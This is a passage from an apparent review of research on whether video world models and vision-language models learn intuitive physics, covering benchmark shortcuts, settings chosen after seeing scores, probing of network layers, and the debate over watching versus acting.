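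Hristov and colleagues also tried to use surprise to detect impossible videos one at a time. They set an error threshold using 24 other versions of the ball scene, then applied it to the 256 test versions. Its accuracy was 54 percent, with possible and impossible videos weighted equally. It flagged about 69 percent of the possible videos as impossible, including every video in which the ball landed safely on the platform.

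Single videos are hard to classify by prediction error because some scenes are harder to predict than others. In Garrido and colleagues' original test of object permanence, V-JEPA's average error was 0.57 on impossible videos and 0.56 on possible ones, with a standard deviation of more than 0.01 within each group. Comparing the videos within a pair removes most of the variation between scenes, which a single threshold can't do. Garrido and colleagues found that a video's highest error separated the groups better than its average error did.

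A poor surprise score doesn't prove that the network contains no relevant information. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish possible from impossible videos using V-JEPA 2's encodings. It was right 58 percent of the time in new scenes, a modest result but better than the 49 percent they got with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels.

### Choosing the settings after seeing the scores

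To measure surprise, researchers must choose a context length, which is the number of opening frames the network receives before it makes a prediction. A short context may leave out an object that later disappears, while a long one leaves less of the video to predict. Garrido and colleagues obtained their best reported scores by trying five context lengths for each property.

Garrido and colleagues intended to show the best performance each model could achieve. But choosing the highest of several noisy scores also rewards luck. On 100 pairs, a model that guesses has an expected score of 50 percent. If it guesses afresh under each of five settings, its best score will average about 56 percent. Scores from one network under different settings are correlated, so the real effect is probably smaller. When they used one context length for everything, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

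The choice can also increase the effect of a shortcut. If one context length makes the model more sensitive to the noise in IntPhys, the procedure will select that length. The Meta researchers who found the splice chose their settings on a separate set of pairs from v1.1.

### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with realistic lighting, shadows and textures. It covers four principles: permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

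Each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it. If the obstacle is there, the ball should hit it and change direction; if not, it should roll straight on. Since each outcome is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a model whose error is always higher when the ball changes direction will get one pair right and the other wrong. Hristov and colleagues built the same protection into their falling-ball test.

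The benchmark has 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long. Something in the scene or a turn of the camera hides the object, often for longer than in earlier tests. The main set has 1,012 videos, and a held-out set, whose answers Meta FAIR keeps private, has 344. The other 60 are for checking a model's settings.

| Model | Method | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
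| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | Latent prediction | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixel prediction | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos-4B | Video generation | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Vision-language | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Vision-language | 55.8 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | Vision-language | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Vision-language | not given | 52.3 | 49.1 |
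| People | Majority of three | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

*Percentage correct, from Bordes and colleagues. Guessing gives 50.*

People did far better than any model, even though they judged one video at a time and couldn't compare it with its partner. The models' scores on the main set are also slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. The main set has 506 pairs, so the best of 12 independent rounds of guessing would average about 53.6 percent, almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored.

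V-JEPA 2's 57.5 percent looks better than that, but the same size of model scored only 53.8 percent when Meta's v1.1 team chose the settings on other videos. On the held-out set, where Bordes and colleagues ran each model only once, V-JEPA 2 was right on 97 of 172 pairs. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in 18. Later latent-prediction models have not improved on this. On the main set, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 47.2 percent and the larger JEP-AV scored 50.0 percent, both consistent with guessing.

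Vision-language models, by contrast, have improved a lot. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs its own tests of leading models on a range of benchmarks and publishes the results on a dashboard, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. On IntPhys 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 77.4 percent and Google's Gemini-4 Argon 74.6. These models had to judge each video on its own, which is harder than choosing between two matching videos.

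### The 2025 ranking of methods

In 2025 Garrido and colleagues ranked latent prediction well ahead of pixel prediction and vision-language models. Newer results don't support that order. On IntPhys 2, the best vision-language models, which are given the harder version of the task, are now far ahead of the latent predictors. On the original IntPhys, much of the latent predictors' lead probably came from the splice. Cosmos-4B scored 85.4 percent there, which suggests that a high score doesn't require V-JEPA's method.

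This doesn't show that training on text and images is a better way to learn physics than latent prediction, because GPT-6 Astra and V-JEPA 2 also differ in size, training data and much else. The answers to the main set of IntPhys 2 have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

Some evidence still supports latent prediction. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 80.6 percent on the continuity videos in InfLevel, which consists of real films and so has no rendering noise. But the giant V-JEPA 2 scored 45.4 percent on the same videos, and every latent predictor tested was at chance on solidity and gravity, which require a longer memory.

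### Matching sights with sounds

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* introduces IntPhys-X, the benchmark used to test JEP-AV on matching sounds to videos. Some questions test whether the model can match a silent video to the recording with the same number of drumbeats. Others concern timing, the size and material of the object struck, and where a sound comes from.

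The researchers used a more careful surprise score for AVJ-WM on this test. A quiet recording is easy to predict whatever the video shows, so a simple comparison of errors would favour it. They therefore calculated

corrected surprise = error with the video − error without the video

Suppose the model's error on a quiet recording is 0.20 with or without the video, so the corrected surprise is 0. On a recording of drumbeats, the error is 0.45 without the video and 0.35 with it, so the corrected surprise is −0.10. The quiet recording has the smaller error, but the drumbeats are the better match because the video helped the model predict them. The score also gives more weight to the moments when the two options differ, much like Xu and Cai's local measure.

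With this score, AVJ-WM was right 81 percent of the time on counting and 88 percent on timing in real recordings. On computer-made clips, which were unlike its training videos, the figures were 48 and 44 percent. The correction removes one source of error but can't make the model's predictions reliable on unfamiliar footage.

Across all the matching questions, the larger JEP-AV averaged 65.5 percent and Gemini-4 Argon 65.3, compared with 94.8 for people. Argon answered 79 percent of the questions about materials correctly with real recordings, but 58.5 percent with computer-generated ones, where the clips differed only in the material. The researchers suspect that it relies on memorized sounds of familiar objects instead of inferring the material from the audio and video.

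The hardest questions involve a ball under one of three cups. A video first shows the cups being swapped, with a different sound for each kind of swap. The model then gets only the sounds of a new series of swaps and must choose the video that shows where the ball ends up. The order of the swaps matters, so counting the sounds isn't enough. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right leaves it on the right, but the reverse order leaves it in the middle. People were right 84 percent of the time, while no model did better than guessing.

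### Controls for a surprise test

Suppose researchers want to test whether a model has learned that a cup falls when nothing supports it. These results suggest the following design:

1. Show the cup sliding to a place where the table either continues or has ended, and in each case let it either stay up or fall. Report the two settings separately, since an average can hide opposite results.
2. Use the same rendering noise in all four videos. Then run untrained networks and a simple program that looks only at the background. If either beats 50 percent, the videos contain a shortcut.
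3. Add mirror images, recoloured cups and fresh recordings of the same event. None of these should change the model's verdict. IntPhys 2 includes triplets of videos that look identical to people but differ in details such as drifting clouds, and Bordes and colleagues gave vision-language models credit only if they got all three right.
4. Measure the error around the cup from the moment the videos diverge, as well as over the whole picture, and compare it with how hard each outcome is to predict without the table in view.
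5. Choose the context length and other settings on different scenes, then run the test once. About 400 pairs are enough to distinguish a score of 55 percent from guessing with reasonable confidence.
6. Apply a fixed threshold to single videos and report how often it raises a false alarm. A robot watching a real cup has no impossible twin of the scene to compare it with.

Hristov and colleagues tested five world models with several of these controls and did not find sufficient evidence that any had consistently higher error on impossible events.

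## Do trained networks simulate or match patterns?

A network that correctly predicts where a ball will roll might be simulating the ball, tracking its position and velocity and using them to compute what comes next. Or it might be matching patterns, predicting the usual outcome of similar scenes from its training. Psychologists have a similar disagreement about how people make such predictions.

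A simulator needs variables such as velocity, which it can reuse for many questions. It should make most of its mistakes where simulation is hard, as in long chains of collisions, where small errors grow. A pattern matcher can work with a separate signal for each task. It should fail in unfamiliar scenes, even when the physics is simple.

### Probing the layers

To find out what information a network holds, researchers train probes on its internal activity. The large version of V-JEPA 2 processes video in 24 layers, and each layer produces a list of 1,024 numbers for every patch. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If a list had only three numbers, 0.5, 2 and 1, and the weights for speed were 2, 1 and −1, the probe would estimate a speed of 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 metres per second. The researchers adjust the probe's weights on some videos and test it on others,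 without changing the network.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, probes could barely distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. Their accuracy jumped to 85–95 percent about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

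The researchers also made videos of a single rolling ball. Probes could recover the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network, the same depth at which impossible events became detectable.

If the network used direction of motion to detect impossible events, the probes for the two tasks should rely on some of the same information. To check this, the researchers trained a series of probes for each task, removing the information each probe used before training the next. They then measured how much the two sets of weights overlapped. The weights for direction covered 7 to 13 percent of those for impossible events, about as much as random weights would. For example, 128 independent combinations of 1,024 numbers cover 12.5 percent of any other set on average.

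Joseph and colleagues compared five predictions of the physics-engine view with their findings:

| If the network worked like a physics engine | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| It would derive acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is available as early as velocity |
| It would store velocity as horizontal and vertical parts | Speed and direction are separate, and speed is available earlier |
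| It would use the same motion variables for different tasks | The signals for direction and for impossible events hardly overlap |
| It would store each variable compactly | Direction is spread over dozens of independent combinations of numbers |
| It would store motion with the object that moves | From about a third of the way through, patches across the picture carry the direction |

*Adapted from Joseph and colleagues.*

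They conclude that these networks use distributed, task-specific signals, which favours accounts based on rules of thumb over a physics engine.

### How much the five findings prove

Several of these findings are also consistent with a simulator. Speed and direction describe a velocity as fully as its horizontal and vertical parts do. The acceleration result is weak because every ball in those videos started from rest and accelerated steadily for two-thirds of a second. A ball accelerating at 6 metres per second squared always ended at 4 metres per second, so a probe that recovered speed would recover acceleration too.

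The small overlap between tasks is also weak evidence against simulation. A ball can vanish while rolling left or right, so knowing its direction doesn't help predict whether the video is impossible. Even in a perfect simulator, the signal for impossible events could therefore be unrelated to direction.

The probes for impossible events also have a more basic problem. Joseph and colleagues trained them on the original IntPhys, where a change in rendering noise reveals which films are impossible. The probes may have detected this change, which would explain why they had so little in common with the probes for motion. Two other results would also fit this explanation. Probes for shuffled videos, which are full of abrupt changes, began to work at the same depth. When the researchers stopped the network from attending to nearby frames in those layers, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78 to 52 percent,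 as expected if the network could no longer compare frames from before and after the noise changed.

Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2. On IntPhys 2, the probes detected impossible events only slightly better than chance, but identified which of four visual styles a video had with about 98 percent accuracy. IntPhys 2 is harder in other ways, so the splice may not explain the whole drop. The results for the rolling ball's speed and direction don't depend on IntPhys.

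### A model that leaves out velocity

Some world models can't simulate motion properly because they encode one frame at a time. A pendulum at the bottom of its swing looks the same whether it is moving left or right, so encoding a single sharp frame can't capture its velocity. If both directions are equally likely, the best single prediction is an average of the two futures, like the grey pixel in LeCun's argument.

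Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM, a JEPA-style world model, in *Frozen in a Frame*. Linear probes recovered objects' positions almost perfectly but could not recover velocity, even from three consecutive encodings. The researchers then gave the model two scenes that looked identical at the start but had opposite velocities. The outcomes ended more than 230 pixels apart in a simulator, but LeWM's predictions separated by less than 1 percent of the true amount.

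Their remedy, TI-JEPA, adds a second code calculated from the differences between recent frames' encodings, and trains the network to predict both codes. In a task where a controller had to bring a pendulum to rest at a target, the average final distance from the target was 55 percent smaller with TI-JEPA than with a model given only the current frame. This limitation doesn't affect V-JEPA 2 in the same way, because its patches span two frames and its encoder combines information from the whole clip.

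### Physics inside video generators

A video generator might represent motion correctly and still produce a physically wrong video. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of motion inside three video diffusion models. They ran each model backwards, turning a real or simulated video into noise step by step, and probed its internal activity along the way.

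Linear probes on the generator WAN averaged 81 percent accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible videos across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71 percent for the large V-JEPA 2. The probes found no usable signal in the compressed video that goes into the generator, so the generator must have made the information easier to extract. But the splice may have helped here too, and on IntPhys 2 every model scored only about 55 to 68 percent.

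Stronger evidence comes from thrown-ball videos that Kang and colleagues designed to test generators. Probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity nearly as well. Esmati and colleagues conclude that generators encode more physics than their videos show, but rely on earlier studies for evidence that the generated videos are wrong.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found speed, direction, momentum and the strength of gravity in three larger generators. Probes worked best on the 1 to 2 percent of patches around the moving object. This result is closer to the physics-engine prediction than Joseph and colleagues' finding that direction spreads across the picture. In two of the generators, probes trained on a rolling ball also worked well on a rolling can after a simple recalibration. However, Kneifl and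 colleagues point out that their probes recover physical states and don't test whether the network applies the laws connecting one state to the next.

Information that a probe can recover may also have little effect on the network's output. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of WAN at a time and measured how much less plausible the generated video became. The layers that mattered most were among the first nine of 30, whereas probes worked best around layer 22.

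### Shuffled and frozen videos

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* tests whether probes use the order of events. The researchers trained probes on normal videos, then tested them on videos with the frames shuffled or with one frame repeated throughout. A simulator depends on the order of the frames, so shuffling them should ruin its predictions.

| Model | IntPhys 2: normal | Shuffled | One frame | MVPBench: normal | Shuffled | One frame |
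|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 78 | 55 | 18 | 94 | 64 | 22 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 61 | 61 | 16 | 95 | 81 | 15 |
| VideoMAE | 76 | 53 | 18 | 92 | 70 | 16 |
| LTX-Video | 43 | 18 | 8 | 84 | 35 | 10 |

*Percentage correct with the most powerful type of probe. For IntPhys 2, a probe had to rate both possible videos in a scene above both impossible ones, which guessing would achieve 17 percent of the time. MVPBench is scored by pairs, so guessing gives 25 percent.*

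A single frame was never enough, so the probes combine information from several frames. Shuffling the frames lowered most models' scores by 16 to 27 points but did not lower V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2, though that result covers only 51 scenes. Most of the models stayed well above chance on shuffled videos, where no object follows a normal path, so part of their success must come from cues that don't depend on the order of events.

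The researchers also retrained the probes with random labels, and the scores fell to about chance or below. This shows that the probes had not simply memorised the structure of the test. This check doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a visual cue that reveals the right answer also becomes useless when the labels are random.

The diffusion model LTX-Video did worst in this comparison, whereas Esmati and colleagues found diffusion models ahead of V-JEPA 2. The type of probe may explain much of the disagreement. With linear probes, like those Esmati and colleagues used, LTX-Video slightly led V-JEPA 2 on MVPBench, 50 percent to 48. It fell behind only with more powerful probes. A ranking of networks by probe accuracy therefore partly reflects how each network arranges its information.

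### The same score with different mistakes

Researchers can also compare a network's mistakes with people's. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with Physion, a benchmark for predicting whether two objects will touch. They trained probes on V-JEPA 2 using about 8,000 videos and tested them on 1,200 others, each judged by about 100 people. V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2 percent and people 74.2, but their majority answers differed on 26.4 percent of the videos.

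Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both sides answer "yes" half the time, they agree on half the videos by chance. Agreement on 73.6 percent then gives κ = (0.736 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.47, close to the 0.48 that Li and colleagues report. Among people, κ was 0.91.

The contrast exaggerates how alike individual people are, because the figure of 0.91 compares the majority votes of two groups of about 50. If 60 percent of people would say "yes" to a video, two individuals would give the same answer 52 percent of the time, but two groups of 50 would have the same majority about 82 percent of the time. V-JEPA 2 also shares some mistakes with people. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only about 61 percent of the videos.

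| Type of event | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Containment | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.0 |
| Towers | 80.3 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 70.6 | 80.3 |
| Dropping | 69.7 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 57.5 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 74.6 | 87.7 |

*Percentage correct, from Li and colleagues.*

Li and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on visible regularities, which work well when the layout of the scene largely determines the answer but not when the answer depends on a chain of later events. The results for DINOv2, which learned only from still images, give this some support. V-JEPA 2 beats DINOv2 by 8 to 15 points on the four types of event where it also beats people, but by less than 4 points on the four where people do better, so learning from video seems to have added little on those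 last four.

Collisions don't fit this explanation well, because they also depend on what happens later, yet V-JEPA 2 does slightly better than people on them. The large gap on rolling and sliding is uncertain because some of those trials are sensitive to how the scene was rendered. Li and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2's encoder with a trained probe but didn't test the predictor, which forecasts hidden parts of a video. They acknowledge that the network may contain something like a simulation that their method didn't use.

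### Changing the motion inside the network

A network with a distributed code can still simulate. It can spread velocity over 50 numbers and use all 50 to compute the next position correctly. The interaction networks of Battaglia and colleagues, which are clearly simulators, use 50 numbers for each effect of one object on another. Of the five findings, the lack of compact variables is therefore the weakest evidence on whether a network simulates.

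A better test is to change the network's internal encoding of velocity and see whether its predictions change as physics requires. Joseph and colleagues did the first half of this by altering V-JEPA 2's encodings so that balls moving in various directions should all appear to move in one chosen direction. When they combined changes based on about 20 probes, the average error fell from 83 to 12 degrees. But they measured the result with another probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would have predicted a different future.

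Kneifl and colleagues did change a generator's output by altering its activity. Balls that would have rolled left rolled right instead, and this method worked more often than asking for the change in the prompt. However, a generator could contain a switch between "rolls left" and "rolls right" without computing motion from velocity.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, come closest to the full test. They trained a generator on videos of a weight on a spring, in which red weights always took 2.1 to 2.9 seconds per swing and blue ones 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. They then showed it the start of a video of a fast red weight. The model often continued with slow motion, matching the weight's colour instead of its speed, much as Kang and colleagues' models gave colour priority over speed.

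The researchers used the weight's position and velocity, and whether they wanted fast or slow motion, to calculate a small change to the network's activity. This change restored roughly the right frequency in the generated video in 86 percent of new cases. The network had therefore retained information about the correct motion even when it followed the colour. A similar edit worked in a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters.

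This could still be pattern matching. Changing slow motion to fast also shifted the weight's colour towards blue, which suggests that the edit selected the familiar combination of fast and blue instead of changing only the speed. A more decisive experiment would be to train a model on a wide range of speeds with a gap, then set the internal velocity to a value in the gap. If the model simulates, the object should move at the new speed and keep its colour.

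The same edit should also correctly change the network's predictions of other events, such as collisions. Suppose a ball is rolling at 1 metre per second towards an identical, stationary ball 0.6 metres away. If researchers raise the network's internal value for the first ball's velocity to 1.5 metres per second, the network should predict a collision after 0.4 seconds instead of 0.6, and the second ball should leave at 1.5 metres per second if no energy is lost. A network that gets both right, in scenes the researchers did not use to find the edit, would be very hard to explain as a pattern matcher. Failure would be less conclusive, because the edit might have disrupted the network or missed part of a velocity representation spread across many units.

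## Is watching enough, or must a learner have built-in concepts or act?

Researchers disagree about how a network that predicts collisions from velocities can get its concepts of objects and motion. Some think that enough video of the right kind will provide them. Others think that designers must build in some concepts, at least that of an object, or that a learner must act on things and see what happens.

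### More and better video

Video is a practical source of training data because there is so much of it. V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video, whereas recordings that include data on the actions that produced the events shown are scarce. Ordinary video also contains plenty of evidence about cause and effect, because it shows people cutting, pouring and dropping things. This may be why V-JEPA learned the most physics from instructional videos.

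Infants seem to need far less. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,700 hours of visual experience by five and a half months, the age at which infants looked longer at a screen that seemed to swing through a box. V-JEPA 2 had several hundred times as much. Perhaps infants simply see more useful things. To test this, Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, from December 2025, compares this model with others on IntPhys 2:

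| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, 1.73 million hours | 52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53 |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54 |
| People | | 96 |

*Percentage correct, from Su and colleagues. Guessing gives 50.*

The paper puts SAYCam at 0.01 percent of V-JEPA 2's training data, though the hours it lists give about 0.03 percent. This tiny amount did about as well as a huge amount of internet video, so video from a child's viewpoint could be extremely efficient training data. Or neither dataset may have taught the networks any of the physics that IntPhys 2 tests. The main test set has roughly 500 pairs, so even a score of 54 percent is within two standard errors of guessing. When every model scores near chance, the test can't show which training data are better.

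Su and colleagues favour the second reading, and conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for current designs. Another version of the paper has a firmer title, *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, but the cautious title fits the evidence better because the researchers trained only one fairly small V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which has at most 194 hours from any one child, a small part of what that child saw. It is also not known how infants would do on IntPhys 2.

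GPT-6 Astra's much higher score on IntPhys 2 is better evidence that a system can learn this kind of physics without a body. But the score doesn't show that video is enough, because the model also learned from text, and OpenAI trains its models partly by trial and error.

Measurements from other sensors can add information that is hard to get from pictures. In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of V-JEPA 2.1 on the same videos of driving, robots and people moving. One copy also had to estimate measurements taken during filming, such as speeds and joint angles. When both copies received only video, probes on the robot footage explained 73 percent of the variation in those measurements for the copy trained to estimate them, and 42 percent for the other. With unfamiliar camera views and measurements that neither copy had trained on, the figures were 21 and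 13 percent. Neither copy acted, so a learner can gain from richer recordings without acting.

### Built-in objects

Besides the evidence from newborn babies and newly hatched chicks, supporters of core knowledge can point out that hidden objects give a learner very little feedback. If a network stops representing a ball while it is behind a screen, the network's error rises only when the ball comes out. Learning is easier for a network that already represents the ball as a separate object, because it only has to learn how objects behave.

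PLATO did better than a similar network that didn't represent objects separately, which supports the argument that a learner needs a built-in concept of objects. Garrido and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from V-JEPA, which did well on IntPhys without being given object outlines.

The change in rendering noise in IntPhys removes the most impressive evidence for that conclusion. V-JEPA's results on other benchmarks, including its high score on support in GRASP, don't depend on the noise, so a network can learn some physical regularities without built-in objects. But V-JEPA showed no significant gain on solidity, which even the youngest infants seem to expect.

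PLATO's results show that built-in objects helped one kind of network learn from simple simulated scenes, but not that they are necessary. PLATO also started with less than infants do according to the core knowledge hypothesis, because it had to learn solidity and continuity from video.

Neither result can establish which concepts, if any, infants are born with. If evolution gave infants their first concepts, it may be fairer to compare V-JEPA 2's million hours of video with the history of the species than with an infant's first five months.

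### What acting can add

The main argument for action is that it lets a learner separate causes from coincidences. In the videos of weights on springs, for example, colour always matched speed. A learner couldn't tell from watching whether colour affected speed, but could find out by repainting a weight and setting it moving again. Similarly, PhysMind can't work out the mass of an object that nothing touches, whereas a robot could push the object to estimate its mass.

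Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by relating their own movements to what they see. They recommend training on video that comes with records of motion or action.

However, someone who watches another person repaint the weight gets the same evidence. Infants also have expectations about hidden objects at two and a half months, when they can hardly pick anything up, so handling objects can't be necessary for those first expectations, though infants do move their eyes and heads. Handling could still matter for what they learn later, such as how collisions work.

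### Puzzles with few attempts

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a system can use physics to reach a goal. Each puzzle is a flat scene of simple objects such as balls, bars and jars, with a goal such as making a green ball touch a blue wall. The player adds one ball, or two in the harder set, choosing the size and position, and can't intervene once the simulator starts. After a failed attempt, the scene resets and the player can try again, up to 100 times.

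The score rewards players who need few attempts. If sₖ is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, the score is a weighted average of s₁ to s₁₀₀, with weights

wₖ = log(k + 1) − log k

A puzzle solved on the first attempt is worth 100 points, on the second 85, on the tenth 50, and on the fiftieth 15.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a network to look at a puzzle's starting scene and a proposed ball and estimate whether adding the ball would solve the puzzle, without predicting how anything would move. Within ten attempts, it solved 81 percent of one-ball puzzles that were variations on its training puzzles, but only 35 percent of those that were a new type. Random placement solved about 7 percent. Another version, which kept learning from its attempts during the test, solved 58 percent of the new-type puzzles, though it had up to 100 attempts at each puzzle to learn from.

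Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the Virtual Tools game at about the same time. Players choose an object as a tool and place it in a similar scene. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019) reports that people solve many kinds of these puzzles efficiently. It attributes this to their prior knowledge, their ability to simulate possible actions, and their learning from both simulated and real attempts. On this account, acting is useful largely because it corrects a model of the world that the player already has.

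### Current models on these puzzles

Vision-language models did badly on PHYRE. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) let the models choose among 25 positions and five sizes for the ball. Even the most advanced models generally solved under 4 percent of 1,000 puzzles on the first attempt, and the best solved 23.1 percent within ten attempts. These figures may slightly understate the models' ability, because some puzzles may have no solution among those 125 choices.

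Newer models still fail on most of the hardest puzzles unless they can experiment. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduced Interphyre, a benchmark based on PHYRE's puzzles. Without experiments, GPT-6 Astra solved 6 and 0 percent of puzzles at the two hardest levels. It solved 100 and 76 percent when it could run trials in the simulator, with up to 25 turns per puzzle, and use lessons that a language model had written down from earlier puzzles.

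At one of these levels, the player drops a ball onto a catapult to throw a second ball at a target. In one puzzle, with the target at position 3.50, dropping the first ball from a height of −0.5 threw the second too far, to 4.78. Dropping it from a height of 0 threw the second ball behind the catapult, to −0.92. A saved lesson was that small changes can have large effects here and that the midpoint was worth trying. With a drop from −0.25, the second ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough.

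Experiments and saved lessons helped far more together than separately:

| | No saved lessons | Saved lessons |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0 | 19 |
| Experiments | 16 | 91 |

*Percentage of puzzles that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved, averaged over the two hardest levels, from Chandra and colleagues.*

These scores aren't comparable with the PHYRE results, because Bakhtin and colleagues thought that consulting the real simulator before each attempt went against the spirit of their benchmark. Still, Sonnet scored 90 percent with saved lessons when it was told only whether each trial had succeeded. Chandra and colleagues did not retrain the models, so the experiments added to knowledge the models had already acquired in other ways.

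Some models learn much more from their own actions than others. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a model has to open a box held shut by a chain of sliding bolts. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded 94.4 percent of the time when they could see which bolts blocked which. When a cover hid the mechanism and they had to find out by pulling bolts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 96.4 percent of the time, but Opus 5.5 only 36.8 percent. In about half of its failures, Opus pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

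### Robots and mazes

V-JEPA 2's robot experiments combined a great deal of watching with under 62 hours of robot video. Assran and colleagues used the predictor trained on that robot video to plan an arm's movements as follows:

1. The program encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. It tries 800 possible movements and predicts the encoding that would follow each.
3. It keeps the movements whose predictions are closest to the goal, tries new ones similar to them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
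4. The robot makes the chosen movement, and the program starts again with a new image.

In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of 20 trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent. But V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the researchers had to find a suitable camera position by hand.

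The predictor learned from records of arm movements that people controlled, so this success doesn't show that a learner must choose its own actions. It also doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on robot data, failed every pick-and-place trial in one of the laboratories, but it was so slow that the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many movements as the predictor.

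AVJ-WM, the model that predicts both sight and sound, also learned from video before it received information about actions. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* reports that, after further training with actions, the model chose a successful route to a goal nine seconds away in 39.6 percent of simulated navigation tests, compared with 26.9 percent for the best diffusion model.

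Zhang and colleagues report that a four-legged robot in a simulated maze succeeded 18 percent of the time with a single-level model and 73 percent with a three-level version of H-JEPA, which predicts on several timescales. Both versions trained on actions, so the improvement shows the value of planning on several timescales but not whether acting is better than watching.

Their test with real robot recordings is more relevant to whether prediction is enough. The room, lighting and objects changed from one recording to the next, and planning scores fell to zero even though the model received the robot's actions. It had encoded the background, which is easy to predict, and discarded the moving arm. Planning recovered when the model was also trained to infer the action between each state and the next. The researchers scored the plans by how closely they followed a human operator's path, and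 did not try them on a physical robot.

### Acting without the knowledge that tests measure

A system can act successfully without doing well on tests of physical knowledge. V-JEPA 2 can move a cup with a robot's gripper but scores close to chance on IntPhys 2. The robot takes a new picture after every movement, so it mostly needs to predict the immediate effect of moving its gripper. It doesn't need to remember an object behind a screen for several seconds.

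Better planning can also raise success without any new physical knowledge. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a network that proposes plans for an H-JEPA model whose weights stay fixed. With four levels, this raised success in the maze from 62 to 88.7 percent. Xu and colleagues found that a crude routine was enough in a simulated pool game, where GPT-4o-mini scored 100 percent by repeating a full-power shot that happened to work.

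Knowing what should happen doesn't guarantee successful action either. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly described how a robot arm should swing towards a green object, but gave identical motor commands on its first and fifth attempts, and both failed. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot control models on throwing objects at targets, which depends on mass, balance and friction. All the models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. Giving the models the true physical properties helped substantially when they threw uniform objects at a single fixed target, so part of the problem was that they did not know those properties.

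PHYRE puzzles come closest to testing both abilities when the player hasn't seen that type of puzzle before and gets only one or two attempts, because the player can't rely on a familiar routine or a long search.

### An experiment to separate the three answers

The matched comparison in *Time-JEPA* suggests how researchers could test all three answers at once. They could train copies of the same network in a simulated home. One copy would control a robot, and the others would learn from exactly the video that the robot recorded:

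| Learner | Information |
|---|---|
| Actor | Video from the robot, whose movements it chooses |
| Watcher | The same video |
| Watcher with objects | The same video, with an outline of every object |
| Watcher with actions | The same video, with a record of the robot's movements |

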